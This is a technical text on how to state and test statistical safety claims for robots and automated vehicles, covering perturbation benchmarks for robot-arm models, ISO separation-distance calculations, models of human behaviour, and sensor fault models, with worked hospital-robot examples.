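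In one test, the conditions are the robot's current walking speed and a newly commanded speed. Weng and colleagues cover all combinations with a grid, so that every combination is within 0.2 m/s of a grid point in both speeds. Each run starts at a randomly chosen point. If the robot falls, the algorithm removes the states that led to the fall from its set of states and tests nearby ones next. If the robot reaches a new state without falling, the algorithm adds that state to the set. The search ends after enough consecutive runs in which the robot neither falls nor leaves the set.

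The formula for failure-free tests gives 342 runs if the tolerated failure probability ε for a run from a random grid point is 0.02 and the permitted chance of error is 0.001. A complete search with one of the humanoid robot Digit's controllers took 619 runs on average, each lasting at most ten seconds.

The sets contain information that a single failure rate would hide. Two of the six controllers had sets of almost equal size, but one handled sudden acceleration better and the other handled sudden braking better. A controller for Cassie, another two-legged robot, coped when the commanded speed switched slowly between two values, and also when it switched very fast, because the robot then kept its current speed. The robot fell at frequencies in between, which a test at only the two ends of the frequency range would have missed.

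Calling a set "almost safe" is still a weaker claim than the third reading. The tolerance ε is an average over the grid points, so a set of 100 equally likely points could include two at which the robot always falls. If there were only one such point, 342 random starts would miss it about 3% of the time. The algorithm also tries many candidate sets before it accepts one, and each unsafe set has a small chance of passing. If it tried 100 unsafe sets, the chance of accepting one could be as high as 10%, compared with 0.1% for a single set. Running 342 fresh tests on the final set would fix this.

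The method also assumes that testers can start the robot in any state they choose and that the points on the grid represent the states around them. The tests don't control friction or the timing of each footstep, which Weng and colleagues assume follow an unknown but fixed distribution. A set found on the simulator's floor may therefore be wrong for a more slippery one, unless the testers make friction another dimension of the grid, which multiplies the number of points.

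Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, worked out the theory for road vehicles. They assume that disturbances stay within fixed limits and that the state of the traffic changes by only a limited amount from one time step to the next. Under the second assumption, a vehicle cannot leave the safe region without first passing through a strip along its edge, so testers can concentrate on that strip and run far fewer tests. Similarly, a hospital robot that moves at most 0.1 m per time step cannot reach a person two metres away in one step. For a tolerance of 0.001 at 99% confidence, Weng and colleagues calculate 4,603 runs, the same number as for one friction value above. They acknowledge that resetting a test to any initial state is realistic only in simulation.

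### Choosing the limits of a range

For conditions that differ from place to place, such as friction, the maker can start by measuring on site. After n independent measurements, the chance that the next one falls below the lowest so far is 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. Nineteen measurements leave a 5% chance, and reducing that to 0.1% takes 999. A range based on nineteen measurements therefore needs a margin below the lowest value.

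Nineteen readings taken in one corridor on one dry morning are not independent, and they don't show how much grip the floor has after mopping. A slip meter measures the grip of its own rubber slider, so the robot's maker has to find out how the readings relate to the grip of the robot's wheels.

Manufacturing tolerances are a better source of perturbation ranges for the robot's own parts. If the speed control is accurate to 5%, a robot set to 1 m/s may travel at 1.05 m/s and need about 10% more room to stop, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Parts also wear. The range for wheel tread should run from the depth on a new wheel to the depth at which the hospital replaces it, so the safety claim depends on the hospital keeping to its maintenance schedule.

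Physical limits can help set a perturbation range when measurements and tolerances are missing. If a scale prevents the robot from setting off with more than 40 kg, the load cannot exceed 40 kg plus the scale's error. Other limits are too wide to be useful. Friction cannot fall below zero, but no wheeled robot can brake on a floor with zero friction, so the maker has to choose a higher minimum and exclude slipperier floors from the operational design domain (ODD).

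A wider range doesn't always make a stronger claim. If the maker of the vibrating robot extends the friction range to 1.2 and treats all values as equally likely, the average contact probability halves from 0.0005 to 0.00025. The robot hasn't changed, but the average now includes more easy floors. Under the third reading, widening the range can't help the maker this way, because adding values can only make the claim harder to meet.

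### Changing one factor at a time

Many test campaigns change one factor and keep the others at their reference values. This makes failures easy to trace to a cause, but it misses interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. For example, the hospital robot with the unbraked trolley would pass a wet-floor test and a full-load test but stop too late on a wet floor with a full load.

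Disturbances that a policy tolerates separately can make it fail a safety test when combined, even if they interact little. On SafetyAnt, one CORE-RL policy failed in 0.8% of episodes without disturbances, 3.1% with a sensing disturbance of 0.06, and 3.5% with an actuation disturbance of 0.06. It passed all three tests, but with both disturbances it failed in 6.4% of episodes and did not pass. Adding the two separate increases to the original rate predicts 5.8%, so most of the rise came from the sum of the separate effects.

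Testing every combination is often impractical. Five factors with three values each give 243 combinations, whereas changing one factor at a time takes only 11 configurations. Those 11 include 50 of the 90 possible pairs of values and miss the 40 in which both factors differ from their reference values. A pairwise design, a standard tool in software testing, includes every pair at least once, and here it also needs just 11 configurations. It can still miss a failure that requires three particular values at once, and like full situation coverage, it gives no failure probability.

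### What benchmarks for robot arms find

The largest published perturbation tests concern robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motion commands. An early example is The COLOSSEUM, a 2024 benchmark by Pumacay and colleagues that varied scene features such as colours, lighting and distracting objects. Most later benchmarks modify LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best models now succeed in well over 90% of episodes.

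LIBERO-PRO moves objects, changes the surroundings, or alters an object's colour, texture or size. According to *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), these changes often cause failures in models that do well on the original tasks. LIBERO-Plus is broader. *See What Matters* (2026) reports that it divides seven factors into 21 components and contains 10,030 test tasks.

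In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the model OpenVLA succeeded in 15.6% of the perturbed tasks, and its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 69.6%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate varied widely by type of perturbation: 93.3% with a changed background, 88.7% with changed lighting, 79.5% with a reworded instruction, 75.8% with image noise, 74.2% with rearranged objects, 56.4% with a moved camera, and 31.9% when the arm started in a different position.

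Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% when the arm's starting position changes, though its model remains weak when the viewpoint changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model that had never trained on the perturbed tasks and found that its success rate fell from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. Conclusions about which factors make robot arms fail therefore go out of date quickly, so a safety claim needs results for the release the buyer will receive.

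In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the robot's hardware and kept the tasks the same. They tested 11 factors at five severity levels each, with 500 episodes per condition. Pooled over eight models, the success rate fell from 93.2% without perturbation to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five levels. They publish the perturbation ranges in physical units. The table gives success rates for two of the models, averaged over all severity levels.

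| Factor | Range tested | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| Fixed camera turned | 2–25° | 86.7% | 32.9% |
| Fixed camera moved around the workspace | 5–50° of arc | 74.2% | 29.5% |
| Camera's field of view | ±2–18° | 92.9% | 65.8% |
| Wrist camera mount | 1–15°, 2–30 mm | 67.4% | 82.3% |
| Calibration between camera and arm | 2–25° | 75.1% | 96.8% |
| Strength of executed commands | ±5–50% | 93.2% | 96.8% |
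| Control rate (normally 20 Hz) | 5–100 Hz | 84.6% | 55.7% |
| Noise in the reported hand position | 2–50 mm, 0.5–8° | 96.8% | 92.7% |
| Robot base moved | 1–15 cm, 2–25° | 78.3% | 85.9% |
| Table height | ±1–10 cm | 92.2% | 55.5% |
| Size of gripper pads | ±5–25% | 88.9% | 87.0% |

π0.5 has the better average, 84.6% against 71.0%, but that average gives every factor equal weight. A laboratory with firmly mounted cameras and poor calibration might be better off with X-VLA. The severities need weights as well. If a robot's calibration never drifts by more than 2 degrees between services, its owner should look up the result at that level and ignore the one at 25 degrees.

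Training on one kind of perturbation did not protect against others. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version also trained on the LIBERO-Plus perturbations. The extra training raised the success rate with a turned camera from 70.1% to 86.7%, but made almost no difference when the calibration was wrong. Each test changed one factor, on one type of simulated arm.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models with 22 perturbations at three severities. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without perturbation and from 40% to 63% with it. On average, the models kept 33% of their original success rate when something blocked part of the camera's view, 39% with noise in the reported hand position, 48% with delayed commands, 70% with dropped commands and 78% with an extra object on the table.

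Averages hide large differences between models. Under motion blur, one model retained 2% of its original success rate and another retained 69%. Performance also fell as the blur became more severe, with π0.5 retaining 67% under mild blur, 36% under medium and 0.5% under strong. A claim of robustness to motion blur therefore needs to state the maximum blur it covers.

Some of these numbers warrant caution. One model retained about 68% of its success at all three levels of blur. A loss that appears at the mildest level and then stays constant may come from the test setup rather than the blur. Chen and colleagues could check this by running the perturbation software at zero strength, which should reproduce the original success rate.

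The two benchmarks also give conflicting results for noise in the reported hand position. In LIBERO-MOR, the success rates of all seven models fell by about half or more. In LIBERO-RIG, those of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, which appear in both benchmarks, fell by almost nothing. A gap this large could depend on where the noise enters the system. When Cui and colleagues fed the noise to the controller that moves the arm as well as to the model, a 2 cm error reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success on one set of tasks from 96% to 47%. But Chen and colleagues describe their noise as affecting only the model's inputs, so the conflict remains unexplained. A range for "position noise" should at least specify the size of the error and which part of the system receives it.

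### Task failures and harmful events

These success rates don't measure safety. LIBERO checks whether the arm completed its task, and its scenes contain no people. An arm that stops because something blocks its camera counts as a failure, and so does one that sweeps a glass off the table. An arm that hits something on the way can still count as a success if it completes the task.

In the CORE-RL results, GS and colleagues list missed goals and safety violations separately. Without noise, one SafetyAnt policy exceeded its safety budget in 97.5% of episodes and failed its task in 16%. With sensing noise of 0.05, it never exceeded the budget, but only because it no longer ran properly, and it failed the task in 86% of episodes. On SafetyPointGoal, the same noise made another policy less safe. It exceeded its budget in 26% of episodes instead of 11%, but still reached the goal in 95%. A benchmark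 that recorded only task success would show a large decline for the first policy and a small one for the second, but would not show the changes in safety.

GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if it misses the goal or exceeds the safety budget. Combining the two makes sense because a policy that ended every episode immediately would never violate a safety limit, but no buyer would want it. In the first CORE-RL table, the SafetyPointGoal policy failed in 68% of episodes with both noises at 0.10. It missed the goal in 63% and exceeded the safety budget in 15%, up from 2% without noise, with some episodes counted in both groups. A safety claim about this policy should use the 15% figure rather than the 68% failure rate.

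Stopping can also cause harm. If the hospital robot loses its camera image and stops in front of a fire door, the delivery would still count as safe under a claim about contact, because the robot touched nobody. The hospital may want a second claim that defines a blocked exit as the harmful event.

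## Human behaviour as part of the scenario model

Unlike floor friction, a nurse's behaviour depends on what the robot does, so a range of walking speeds only partly describes it. Testers represent people in four main ways, and each supports a different claim.

| Representation | Claim it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed worst-case limits | The robot has stopped by the time anyone within the limits reaches it | Real people exceed the limits |
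| Replayed recordings | The robot avoids these people if they move exactly as they did before | A replayed person never steps aside for the robot |
| Simulated people who react | A failure probability for people who follow the simulated rules | Real people follow other rules |
| Trials with real people | A failure probability for people like the participants, in a similar setting | Participants are few, and they know about the test |

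### The protective separation distance

The best-developed worst-case method comes from collaborative robots, or cobots. A safety system monitors the distance between the robot arm and the nearest person and stops the arm if that distance falls below the protective separation distance. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* defines this limit as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the workspace.

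The definition comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, ISO has since incorporated its content into ISO 10218-2. The 2024 final draft of that standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, has a clause on this method.

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the formula from the specification as

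S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose the hospital pharmacy has a robot arm that packs medicines. It moves towards a pharmacist at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react to her and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s. These values and the last two in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Pharmacy arm |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m |
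| S_r | Distance the arm covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| S_s | Distance the arm covers while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far someone can reach in before the sensors respond | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty about the positions of the person and the arm | 0.10 m |
| **S_p** | | **1.45 m** |

Bricher and Müller count the person's movement only during the reaction time, because their robot slows down instead of stopping. For a robot that stops, the calculation includes the person's movement until the arm is at rest, as in the version of the formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*.

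The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is an assumption from the specification. Bricher and Müller explain that it applies at distances above 0.5 m if no sensor measures the person's actual speed. Below 0.5 m, the assumed speed is 2.0 m/s.

If the pharmacist runs at 3 m/s, S_h rises to 1.50 m and the required distance to 2.15 m, so the 1.45 m limit is 0.70 m too short. Even if the sensors locate her exactly and she doesn't reach out, she meets the arm after 0.38 s, while it is still moving at about 0.4 m/s. The shortfall grows by 1.4 m for every second the arm takes to react and stop, so a slow camera system makes it much larger.

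The maker can therefore claim only that the arm stops in time for anyone who approaches at up to 1.6 m/s. The approach speeds in ISO 13855, the standard on how far to place safeguards from a hazard, cover walking and arm movements but not running, jumping or falling (ISO, 2010). ISO has since published a newer edition, *Safety of machinery* (2024), so a maker should also state which edition it used to calculate a distance.

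The formula doesn't rule out contact either, because the pharmacist can still walk into the stopped arm. Under a claim about "any contact with a person", that would count as a failure.

By the same arithmetic, a worst-case claim would be demanding for the delivery robot. Suppose a person steps out of the blind doorway 0.5 m ahead and walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. With a full load on a dry floor and a reaction time of 0.2 s, the robot can stop before they meet only if it passes the doorway at 0.23 m/s or less. If the person runs at 3 m/s, no speed is low enough, because they reach the robot before it reacts.

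### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

A worst-case claim therefore has to leave out some human behaviour. Safety standards usually cover only behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable". The most explicit attempt to define this term comes from IEEE 2846, a standard on what an automated vehicle should assume about other road users. An overview of the standard defines it as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022).

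Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) apply the standard to driving scenarios and describe its method. The developer defines a general scenario, lists the quantities that describe how each road user moves, decides which ones matter for safety, and sets limits on them. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the standard requires limits on walking speed, turning speed and response time. It doesn't specify the values of these limits, but according to *WG*, the web page of the IEEE group that wrote the standard, a companion document from 2024 gives guidance on choosing them.

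The choice is difficult because published speeds vary widely. IEEE's literature review includes average speeds of 1.5 and 1.93 m/s at crossings, and maximums of 1.8 m/s for walking in a laboratory and 4.0 m/s for jogging. One entry for running across a road is 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. Some people therefore walk faster than the 1.6 m/s assumed for the pharmacy arm. At 1.93 m/s, the arm's distance would be 0.17 m too short, although the 0.30 m allowed for reaching and position errors might cover this.

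Even with the "measurable rate" criterion, someone has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before a claim may exclude it, because a hospital that records its corridors for long enough can measure a rate for almost anything. If staff run past the doorway once in 2,000 passes, running is foreseeable under the IEEE definition, but the calculation for the pharmacy arm doesn't include it.

For road vehicles, authorities have chosen different limits. IEEE cites a German regulation that lets an automated vehicle assume the car in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². One of the driver models in UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses 7 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 20 m at 10 m/s² and in 29 m at 7 m/s², so a following car designed for 7 m/s² could be nearly 9 m too close if the car in front brakes at 10 m/s².

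The IEEE group includes car makers, suppliers, universities and governments. According to its overview, the standard provides a framework for acceptable risk but sets no pass or fail criteria for a given scenario. The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, or guarantee the safety of the whole system. For the delivery robot, the maker decides on the limits unless the hospital asks to see them and objects.

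Foreseeable behaviour includes breaking the rules, and the design of a task can show where to expect it. Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues classify robot workcells by how often people need to enter them and how much kinetic energy the robot has, in *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios*, guidance published by the University of York. They expect misuse where people need frequent access but the robot stands behind conventional guards, because workers then have a practical reason to bypass the guards.

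The delivery robot could create a similar incentive. If its medicine drawer opens only at the ward desk, a nurse in a hurry may block the corridor and try to force the drawer. The maker can use how urgently wards need their medicines to estimate how often this will happen, rather than treating it as one nurse's unpredictable lapse.

### The careful driver as a benchmark

UN Regulation 157 instead sets its standard by what a good human driver could have prevented. The United Nations (2020) lists it as in force since January 2021. UNECE, the UN commission responsible for it, defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

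Two computer models of such a driver help testers apply this definition. A tester simulates a dangerous situation, such as a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead. If the modelled driver cannot avoid a collision, the situation counts as unpreventable.

The first is a threshold model. It detects a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, waits 1.15 s, and then brakes hard if a collision is less than 2 s away. The second is an anticipating model, which predicts whether the two paths will cross and, after a delay of 0.75 s, brakes in proportion to the danger.

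Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested two human benchmark models on 38 real near-crashes. The data came from a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years. In 24 of the 38 cases, a driver who did nothing would have crashed.

| | Threshold model | Anticipating model |
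|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the real driver (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The real drivers had no crashes, partly because the sample was made up of near-crashes, which by definition the driver escapes. But only three of the 685 cut-in events from which the sample was drawn were crashes, so real drivers rarely failed in such situations. Olleja and colleagues also suspect that the sample contains average or slightly risky drivers, in which case careful drivers would probably have braked even earlier.

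The threshold model crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly. At a sideways speed of 1.5 m/s, a car moves 1.7 m during the fixed delay of 1.15 s, far enough to be well into the next lane. The anticipating model, by contrast, can respond to small movements within a lane that a careful driver would ignore. In five cases, it braked more than 2 s before the real driver did.

What a safety claim means depends on how the benchmark human driver is modelled. If the modelled driver reacts too late, some preventable crashes count as unpreventable, and an automated car can pass despite having those crashes. If the modelled driver is too cautious, the automated car has to avoid crashes that no careful human could have avoided.

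The delivery robot's maker could use a similar benchmark, such as a careful porter pushing a trolley past the same doorway. The benchmark would need the same validation against the behaviour of real porters, including in near misses.

### Replaying recorded people

Olleja and colleagues tested the driver models by replaying recorded events. From the moment the real driver began to brake, they held the car at constant speed instead, until the model initiated braking and took over. The other car followed its recorded path whatever the modelled driver did.

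This approach is reasonable for the last second before a crash, when the other driver has little time to respond. It is less convincing when the anticipating model brakes two seconds early, because the larger gap might have led a real driver to change lanes differently.

Replay can produce contacts in a corridor that would never happen in reality. A new release that drives at 0.9 m/s instead of 1 m/s reaches a doorway 10 m away about a second later. In the replay, a nurse who waited for the old robot to pass before stepping out now steps out directly in front of the new one, although a real nurse would have waited for that one too.

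Replay can also hide contacts that would happen with a real person. Suppose a visitor heard the old robot's motor and stopped to let it pass. If the maker fits a quieter motor, the replayed visitor still stops, but a real one might not. Replay errors can therefore make the robot look safer as well as less safe, so replay isn't a conservative test.

Recordings have one major advantage over invented behaviour, which is that someone actually moved that way. They are most useful for testing whether the robot detects people and predicts their next steps. A replayed episode becomes weaker evidence about contacts the further the tested robot departs from the recorded robot's timing and path. Testers could report this difference for every episode and exclude episodes where it exceeds a limit set before they see the results.

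### Simulated people who react

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian laboratory, and PAL Robotics, a Spanish manufacturer, tested an industrial robot around simulated people who react to it. In *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated PAL's TIAGo OMNI Base, a wheeled robot with two laser scanners, in an Amazon warehouse with two people. A program called HuNavSim generated the people's movements. Its social force model moves each person as if the goal pulled them forward and obstacles pushed them away, and its behaviour trees add individual reactions to the robot.

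GPT-4.1, a language model that can also interpret images, decided where the people went. It received a labelled map, the robot's route and a requirement to violate, such as keeping a safe distance. It described a scene, gave each person a job and chose the points they would walk through. After each simulation, the model received the results and revised the people's paths, up to four times per scene. It also received descriptions of earlier scenes, so that it would invent different ones. The researchers generated ten scenes for each route and requirement.

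The baseline was the same language model without the results or the memory of earlier scenes. The table shows averages for the tests aimed at collision avoidance.

| Route | Distance to nearest object, without feedback | Distance to nearest object, with feedback | Collisions with people, without feedback | Collisions with people, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 m | 0.67 m | 0.2 | 3.7 |
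| 2 | 3.72 m | 0.81 m | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.95 m | 0.39 m | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 3.43 m | 1.43 m | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.23 m | 1.50 m | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Changing the paths of two people raised the average number of collisions across the five routes from 1.1 to 4.0, even though the robot, its software, the warehouse and the rules for how people reacted stayed the same. The collision count rose nineteenfold on route 2 but barely changed on route 4. A collision rate from simulated pedestrians is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also publish how they chose the pedestrians' paths.

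The counts are not failure probabilities, because one run can contain many collisions and the language model was used to search for violations. Nobody knows how often people in a real warehouse would walk these paths.

With feedback, the scene descriptions and the people's jobs varied more, but in the collision tests the paths of the robot and the people varied less on all five routes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the version without feedback explored more broadly, rather like a random search. A maker who advertises "hundreds of different human behaviours" should therefore measure variety in the movements rather than in the descriptions.

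Results also varied widely between repeated runs of the same scene. Wu and colleagues ran the scenes with the best and worst scores 30 times each. In the collision tests, the standard deviation of the collision count was 5.6 for the scenes that had come closest to violating the requirement and 2.7 for those that had stayed furthest from doing so.

They also argue that the language model makes the simulated people more realistic, for example by giving them plausible warehouse jobs. This may be true of where people go, but none of their measurements compares the simulated people with real ones. Contact depends more on how people react at close range. Suppose the delivery robot fails to stop in time in 4% of doorway passes, and real people jump clear in half of those cases. The contact probability is then 0.02. If the simulated people jump clear 90% of the time, the test gives 0.004, and if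 they never do, as in a replay, it gives 0.04, a tenfold difference for the same robot.

Testers can check for this by running the same configurations with several reaction rules, including one in which people ignore the robot. The study with PAL Robotics kept the rules fixed, so it shows the effect of people's paths but not of their reactions.

### Trials with real people

Trials with volunteers avoid the need to invent human reactions, but testers cannot ask people to step blindly in front of a moving robot. Trials therefore tend to include little of the behaviour that matters most for safety. Testers can reduce the danger by slowing or padding the robot, but volunteers may then take less care than they would near the real product. Wu and colleagues give the risk of injury and the cost as reasons for using simulation.

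Having few participants limits the statistical evidence, just as having few configurations does. If 30 volunteers each pass the robot 100 times without contact, the 95% upper bound on the contact rate is 9.5%, as it would be for 30 independent tests, rather than the 0.1% for 3,000.

People behave more naturally when they are observed in normal use, as in the recordings behind the near-crash study, but the volunteers in that study were younger than typical drivers. In the full study, 51% were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed American drivers. In the 38 near-crashes, 66% were under 35. A hospital that recruits its own staff for a trial would also have an unrepresentative sample, because nurses and porters know the building and most patients and visitors do not.

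### When people adapt to the robot

So far, people's behaviour has depended on what the robot does in the moment. It also depends on what they have learned from earlier encounters. If p_π(h) is the share of people who behave in way h once they are used to a policy π, and θ_π(h) is the contact probability for that behaviour, the overall contact probability is

θ(π) = Σ p_π(h) θ_π(h).

The weights now depend on the policy, as the subscript shows. A new policy therefore changes both factors, but a test that reuses last year's corridor recordings updates only the second.

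In the earlier blind doorway example, with invented numbers, 10% of people at first step out without looking. A new software release halves the contact probability both for them and for those who look.

| | Person looks | Person doesn't look | Average if 10% don't look | Average if 40% don't look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 0.005 | 0.155 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| New release | 0.0025 | 0.0775 | 0.010 | 0.0325 |

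In tests with the original mix of people, the update halves the contact rate. But staff may notice that the robot now stops more reliably and no longer bother to look. If the share who don't look rises to 40%, the contact rate rises to 0.0325, compared with 0.020 before the update. The update reduces contacts only if that share stays below about 23%.

People also adapt to robots in ways other than trusting them. Some will jump in front of a robot to see whether it stops, and they will enjoy this more if it always does. Visitors may crowd around it to take photographs, which leaves it less room to move and hides other people from its sensors. Drivers might similarly learn that they can always cut in ahead of a car that brakes as early as the anticipating driver model.

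Curiosity about the robot is probably greatest in the first week, and trust builds up over months, so a short trial can overstate curiosity and miss the growth in trust. New patients and visitors keep arriving, so a hospital always has some people who have never encountered the robot.

There is little published evidence on the size of such effects. Fogliazza and colleagues report that their assumptions about the surroundings of their demonstration workcell held only partly in operation. They recommend monitoring to revise these assumptions but give no figures. The maker can still publish a contact probability for each type of behaviour and state the largest share of inattentive people for which the claim holds. The hospital can then count how many people look before stepping out, both before an update and some months after.

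Worst-case claims are less sensitive to adaptation, because they cover every behaviour within the limits regardless of how common it is. But they fail if adaptation takes people beyond the limits. For example, a pharmacist who has seen the arm stop many times may start to lunge past it for a dropped packet, faster than the assumed speed.

### People whom the average leaves out

Standards for industrial robots assume that the people nearby are workers. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 on the robot itself, excludes healthcare robots, mobile platforms and service robots that the public can use. ISO also excludes robot applications to which the public or non-working adults have access. The pharmacy arm could fall within the standard if only staff can enter the room, but the delivery robot does not. Its maker can still use the separation formula, but has to justify the speeds assumed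 for patients, visitors and children.

Changing the walking speed is not enough to represent children, disabled people and patients. A small child can run out from behind a trolley that would not hide an adult. A wheelchair user cannot sidestep, and the chair's footrests extend in front of the body at ankle height. A deaf visitor won't hear a warning tone, and an unsteady patient may fall into the robot's path, which the approach speeds in ISO 13855 do not cover. IEEE's standard has a category for vulnerable road users other than pedestrians and cyclists, but its literature review found gaps in the data on them.

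An average can hide a high risk to a small group. Suppose wheelchair users make up 2% of the people who come out of the blind doorway and have a contact probability of 0.2, while everyone else has a probability of 0.0163. The average is still 0.02. A trial without wheelchair users would give 0.0163 and look like a fair estimate of the average, although the missing group is 12 times as likely to be hit as everyone else.

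Testing more ordinary deliveries would correct this slowly. If 2% of deliveries meet a wheelchair user, the 2,995 contact-free deliveries that support the hospital's overall limit include about 60 such meetings. Those 60 support an upper bound of 4.9% for wheelchair users, almost 50 times the overall limit. To claim the same limit for wheelchair users, the maker needs 2,995 contact-free tests with them. Most of these tests would have to be simulated, using a model built from the movements of real wheelchair users.

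## Sensing faults as part of the scenario model

The stopping distances calculated for the blind doorway assume that the hospital robot's sensors work. If the camera delivers images half a second late, a robot travelling at 0.8 m/s covers another 0.4 m before it starts to brake, and it may have only 0.5 m to stop at that doorway. The scenario model therefore has to cover sensor faults during a delivery as well as events in the corridor.

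### Four kinds of disturbance

| Kind | Examples | Can a claim exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | Small random errors in every distance reading | No, because a working sensor always has some |
| Degradation by the surroundings | Glare from a window, dust, rain | Yes, as a limit of the operational design domain (ODD) |
| Component faults | Missing readings (dropout), a frozen image, a constant error (bias), delay, lost calibration | Yes, but the claim then covers only deliveries with working sensors |
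| Deliberate interference | A laser pointed at the camera, tape over the scanner | Usually, except for foreseeable pranks |

The claim has to state each exclusion. Leaving out glare is reasonable if the hospital can fit blinds. Leaving out component faults is harder to justify to a buyer, because nobody in the corridor can tell that a camera has frozen. Deliberate interference is hard to include in a failure probability, because attackers choose their moment and repeat whatever works, which makes its past frequency a poor guide to its future frequency. But a child covering the scanner with a hand is foreseeable misuse, and the maker has to address it.

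*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) groups electronic noise, dead pixels and dirt on the lens as sensor-level artifacts. That grouping makes sense for a program that repairs images, but the differences matter for a safety claim because the noise is always there, a dead pixel stays until someone replaces the camera, and dirt stays until someone wipes it off.

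### What a fault model specifies

A fault model is the part of the scenario model that describes sensing faults. It needs at least six entries, shown here with invented values.

| Entry | Hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Type | The front camera keeps repeating its last image |
| Size | The whole image (for a bias, the error in centimetres) |
| Onset | A random moment during the delivery |
| Duration | Until someone restarts the camera |
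| Sensors affected | The camera alone in 95% of cases, the laser scanner as well in 5% |
| Detection | The robot notices 90% of these faults within 0.5 s |

The CORE-RL noise grids specify the type and size of the noise but cover only ordinary noise. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts fault types into three families. Value faults change the readings, timing faults change when the readings appear to have been taken, and availability faults remove information, either by leaving a gap or by repeating an old reading.

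One event can cause faults from two families, as happened to NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity in May 2021. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, a glitch about 54 seconds into its sixth flight lost one navigation image. The camera took 30 images a second, so the gap was tiny, but the glitch also gave every later image a wrong timestamp. The navigation software then kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung by more than 20 degrees. It still landed within about 5 m of its target, partly because its designers had allowed for timing errors and partly because the software does not use camera images in the last phase of landing. A test that deleted one image without changing the timestamps would not have reproduced the problem.

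### Frozen and missing images

A frozen image can be more dangerous than no image, because it looks valid. If the hospital robot's camera freezes while the doorway is empty, the robot keeps receiving a clear picture of an empty doorway. A simple brightness check detects a black image but not a frozen one.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two faults on a simulated robot arm doing LIBERO tasks with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. The table gives results for the model π0.5 when the wrist camera failed at the start, with 150 episodes per condition.

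| | No fault | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Contact force above 100 N for at least five time steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

The commanded movements were almost the same size under both faults, but their direction changed differently over time. For about the first second after the wrist image froze, the commands closely matched normal ones because the old image was still nearly right. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, their direction had almost no relation to normal. This is probably because the gripper never gets closer to the object in a frozen image, so the model keeps acting on a distance the arm has already covered.

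Up-to-date readings from the arm's joints did not prevent this. *WasserMan* (2026), a benchmark for underwater robot arms, found the same on tasks such as turning a valve. When the first image was repeated for the whole episode, the arm did not keep its normal behaviour, even with up-to-date joint readings.

A fault's onset time matters as much as its type. When Suh and colleagues froze the wrist image after the gripper had closed, π0.5 completed 69.3% of tasks, and the share of episodes with sustained high force fell from 36.0% to 2.0%. A fault model that omits onset time could therefore be consistent with either high-force rate.

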